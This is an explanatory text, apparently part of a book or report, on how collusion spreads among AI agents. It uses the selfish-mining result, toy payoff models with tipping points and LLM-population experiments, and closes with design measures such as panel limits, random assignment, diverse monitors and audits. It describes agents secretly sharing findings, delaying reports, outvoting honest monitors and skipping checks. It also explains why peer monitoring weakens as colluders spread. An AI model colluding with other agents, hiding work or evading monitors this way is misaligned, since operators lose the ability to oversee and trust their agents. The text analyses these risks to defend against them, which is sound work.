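Let γ be the share of honest miners that build on the coalition's block in a tie. The coalition earns more than its share of computing power if that share is above

(1 − γ)/(3 − 2γ),

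which is a third if γ is 0, a quarter if γ is 1/2, and zero if γ is 1. The table gives the coalition's share of all rewards, using Eyal and Sirer's formula.

| Coalition's share of computing power | Reward share if γ = 0 | Reward share if γ = 1/2 | Reward share if γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13.0% | 18.2% | 23.5% |
| 30% | 27.3% | 32.7% | 38.1% |
| 40% | 48.4% | 52.6% | 56.7% |

Above the threshold, each member earns more as the coalition grows. With γ at 1/2, members earn about 9% more than their fair share in a coalition with 30% of the computing power and 31% more in one with 40%. Outsiders therefore have a reason to join, unlike those in price leadership, and the members want them to. Eyal and Sirer expect such a coalition to grow until it holds a majority and controls the record.

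They argued that Bitcoin's rules at the time let γ approach 1, because miners built on whichever block reached them first and a coalition could flood the network with extra computers that passed on its blocks quickly. They proposed that miners choose at random between tied blocks, which raises the threshold from near zero to a quarter. The analysis assumes that miners care only about income, but some may stay honest on principle.

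AI agents would face a similar problem under any scheme that rewards finished work and lets agents hide it. Suppose a company pays its agents for each software fault they are first to report. A coalition could share its discoveries privately and delay its reports, so that honest agents keep searching for faults it has already found. Whether the coalition earns more this way depends on the rules for late and duplicate reports, which the company can change.

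### A tipping point in honesty

Honest agents may not stay honest if they see colluders earning more. A small model with invented numbers shows how the outcome can depend on the share of agents that collude at the start.

In the secret-handshake game, a colluder earns 5 − 2x points a round and an honest agent 3(1 − x) when a share x of the population colludes, so the colluder leads by 2 + x. Now let honest agents report colluders. Each meeting with an honest agent costs a colluder 4 points on average in penalties, and meetings between colluders cost nothing because neither reports the other. The expected penalty is then 4(1 − x), and honesty pays better if

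4(1 − x) > 2 + x, or x < 0.4.

If colluders start below 40% of the population, they earn less than honest agents and their share falls to zero. If they start above 40%, they earn more and take over. A higher penalty for meeting an honest agent raises this tipping point but never removes it. If a colluder loses s points in such a meeting instead of 4, the tipping point is (s − 2)/(s + 1), which is 67% for a penalty of 8. If the penalty is 2 points or less, collusion spreads however rare it is at first.

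The result reverses if detection improves as collusion spreads. For example, the expected penalty could instead be 6x, which is small while colluders are rare.

| Colluders' share | Honest agent earns | Colluder earns if reports become rarer | Colluder earns if detection improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.7 | 1.2 | 4.2 |
| 30% | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 40% | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
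| 70% | 0.9 | 2.4 | −0.6 |

Colluders and honest agents still do equally well when colluders make up 40% of the population, but now colluders spread when they are below that share and decline when they are above it. The population therefore settles at a stable mixture of the two, much as in McNally and Jackson's model of tactical deception.

The answer depends mainly on whether detection rises or falls as the share of colluding agents grows. It should fall if the agents monitor each other, because colluders don't report each other and can outvote honest members on panels. It should also fall if a monitor looks for behaviour that differs from the average, since collusion becomes the average. Detection should rise if an outside operator learns from the cases it catches, or if larger coalitions contain more members willing to inform on the others.

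Both effects could operate at once. If the penalty depends on both past cases to learn from and honest agents to report collusion, it might be 12x(1 − x). Colluders then do better than honest agents when they make up less than 25% of the population, worse between 25% and 67%, and better again above 67%. The population would settle at 25% colluders and look stable, but an influx that pushed their share above 67% would lead to complete collusion. No experiment has yet measured how detection changes with the colluding share among AI agents.

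### What populations of language models do

Experiments have found tipping points in simpler behaviour. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had pairs of agents from groups of 24 or 48 choose between two letters. The agents gained points if their choices matched and lost points otherwise. Once a whole group had settled on one letter, the researchers added agents that always chose the other and measured how many it took to make the whole group switch.

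The share of agents needed to make a group switch letters ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter the group started with. In one Llama 3 population, 2% was about one agent. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned their less favoured letter without any outside pressure. Earlier theory had suggested thresholds of 10% to 40%, and experiments with people had found about 25%.

The experiment can't establish what share of honest agents is safe, because its agents don't care which letter wins, whereas a colluder gains from dishonesty and a monitor is instructed to prevent it. It does show that a threshold measured with one model can be badly wrong for another. It also suggests that a few committed agents could overturn an honest habit that a model only weakly prefers.

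Group size also affects which option a population settles on. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) measured how four models respond to every possible history in a similar game with two words, then used those response rates to simulate populations much larger than they could run directly. For one pair of words, groups of three GPT-4o agents settled on the favoured word 59.9% of the time, groups of ten 72.0%, groups of a hundred 98.1% and groups of a thousand practically always. With another pair, Llama agents that individually preferred one word tended to settle on the other in groups of six or more.

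An operator who tests ten agents and sees mixed results could therefore find that a thousand of them always reach the same outcome, which may be the wrong one. Each of these populations used only one model, so the results don't show whether a mix of models would behave less predictably.

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether agents keep behaving well when they could gain by behaving badly. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote strategies for three games in which each player gains by taking more than its share or contributing less. Half the prompts asked for a Collective attitude and half for a Selfish one. In a game about contributing to a common fund, the total payoff of Claude and GPT groups collapsed once the share of Collective strategies fell to about 40%. Gemini groups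 did well even when every strategy was Selfish.

The researchers then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whichever model and attitude earned more. The table shows where the populations ended up. Welfare is 0% for the worst possible total payoff and 100% for the best.

| Game | Collective share, groups of 4 | Collective share, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
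| Paying into a common fund | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a shared disaster | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to chance. Some groups of four happen to consist entirely of Collective agents, and these groups do very well and attract imitators. This almost never happens in groups of 64. Agents in small groups also gain less by not contributing. In the common-fund game, a contributor gets back half of its own contribution in a group of four but only about 3% in a group of 64.

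These Selfish agents have no private agreement and don't favour each other, so they are closer to the cheaters of evolutionary theory than to a coalition. The players were also anonymous, and nobody could report or punish anyone. The results reasonably show what imitation does without oversight, and they suggest that a large population won't keep itself honest merely because it started with an honest majority.

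### What a designer can set

An operator rarely knows how many of its agents collude, but it can limit the share that do. Cutting that share from 20% to 10% reduces the chance of a colluding majority on a panel of five from 5.8% to 0.9%, which is slightly better than keeping the share at 20% and enlarging the panel to eleven. The limit has to apply to owners as well as agents, since one owner could otherwise register a hundred agents and fill the panels with them. Requiring a deposit for each agent would make registering that many expensive.

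Random assignment takes little effort, but it protects the panel only if colluders can't influence it. The operator should finalize the case before drawing the panel and allow a new draw only for reasons that a losing party can't create. The operator could also keep panellists from learning who else is judging the case, which would make it harder for colluders to find each other or for an outsider to bribe panellists.

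To assemble a diverse panel of monitors, the operator can test candidates on the same examples and choose those that seldom fail together. The examples should include deliberate attempts to mislead them. Kohli calculates that halving the average correlation among nine judges to 0.20 would raise their effective votes from 2.2 to 3.5. Adding a simple program or a person to the panel may add more independence than adding another language model. By contrast, Lee's pricing experiments showed that some mixtures of sellers' models may collude more successfully than either model does alone.

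Replacing agents can push a population back across a tipping point. In the model where reports become rarer, a population with 50% colluders moves toward complete collusion. If the operator replaces a random quarter of the agents with honest ones, the colluding share falls to 37.5%, and honesty has the higher payoff from then on. In the model where detection improves with the colluding share, the same replacement has no lasting effect, because the share drifts back to 40%. The newcomers also have to stay honest. In Cahyono's experiments, many new partners soon learned to skip checks when skipping was still rewarded.

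Outside audits can remove the tipping point altogether, because the chance of an audit doesn't depend on how many agents are willing to make a report. If audits cost each colluder A points a round on average, on top of the penalty from reports, honesty pays better when

4(1 − x) + A > 2 + x, or x < (2 + A)/5.

With A at 1, the tipping point moves from 40% to 60%. With A at 3, honest agents score higher than colluders whenever the share of colluders is below 100%. Auditing each agent once in ten rounds would raise A to 3 if the audits always found collusion and the fine were 30 points. If they found only half the cases, the fine would have to be 60 points. If colluders could outvote or persuade the auditor, the tipping point might return, because audits would become less effective as colluders spread.
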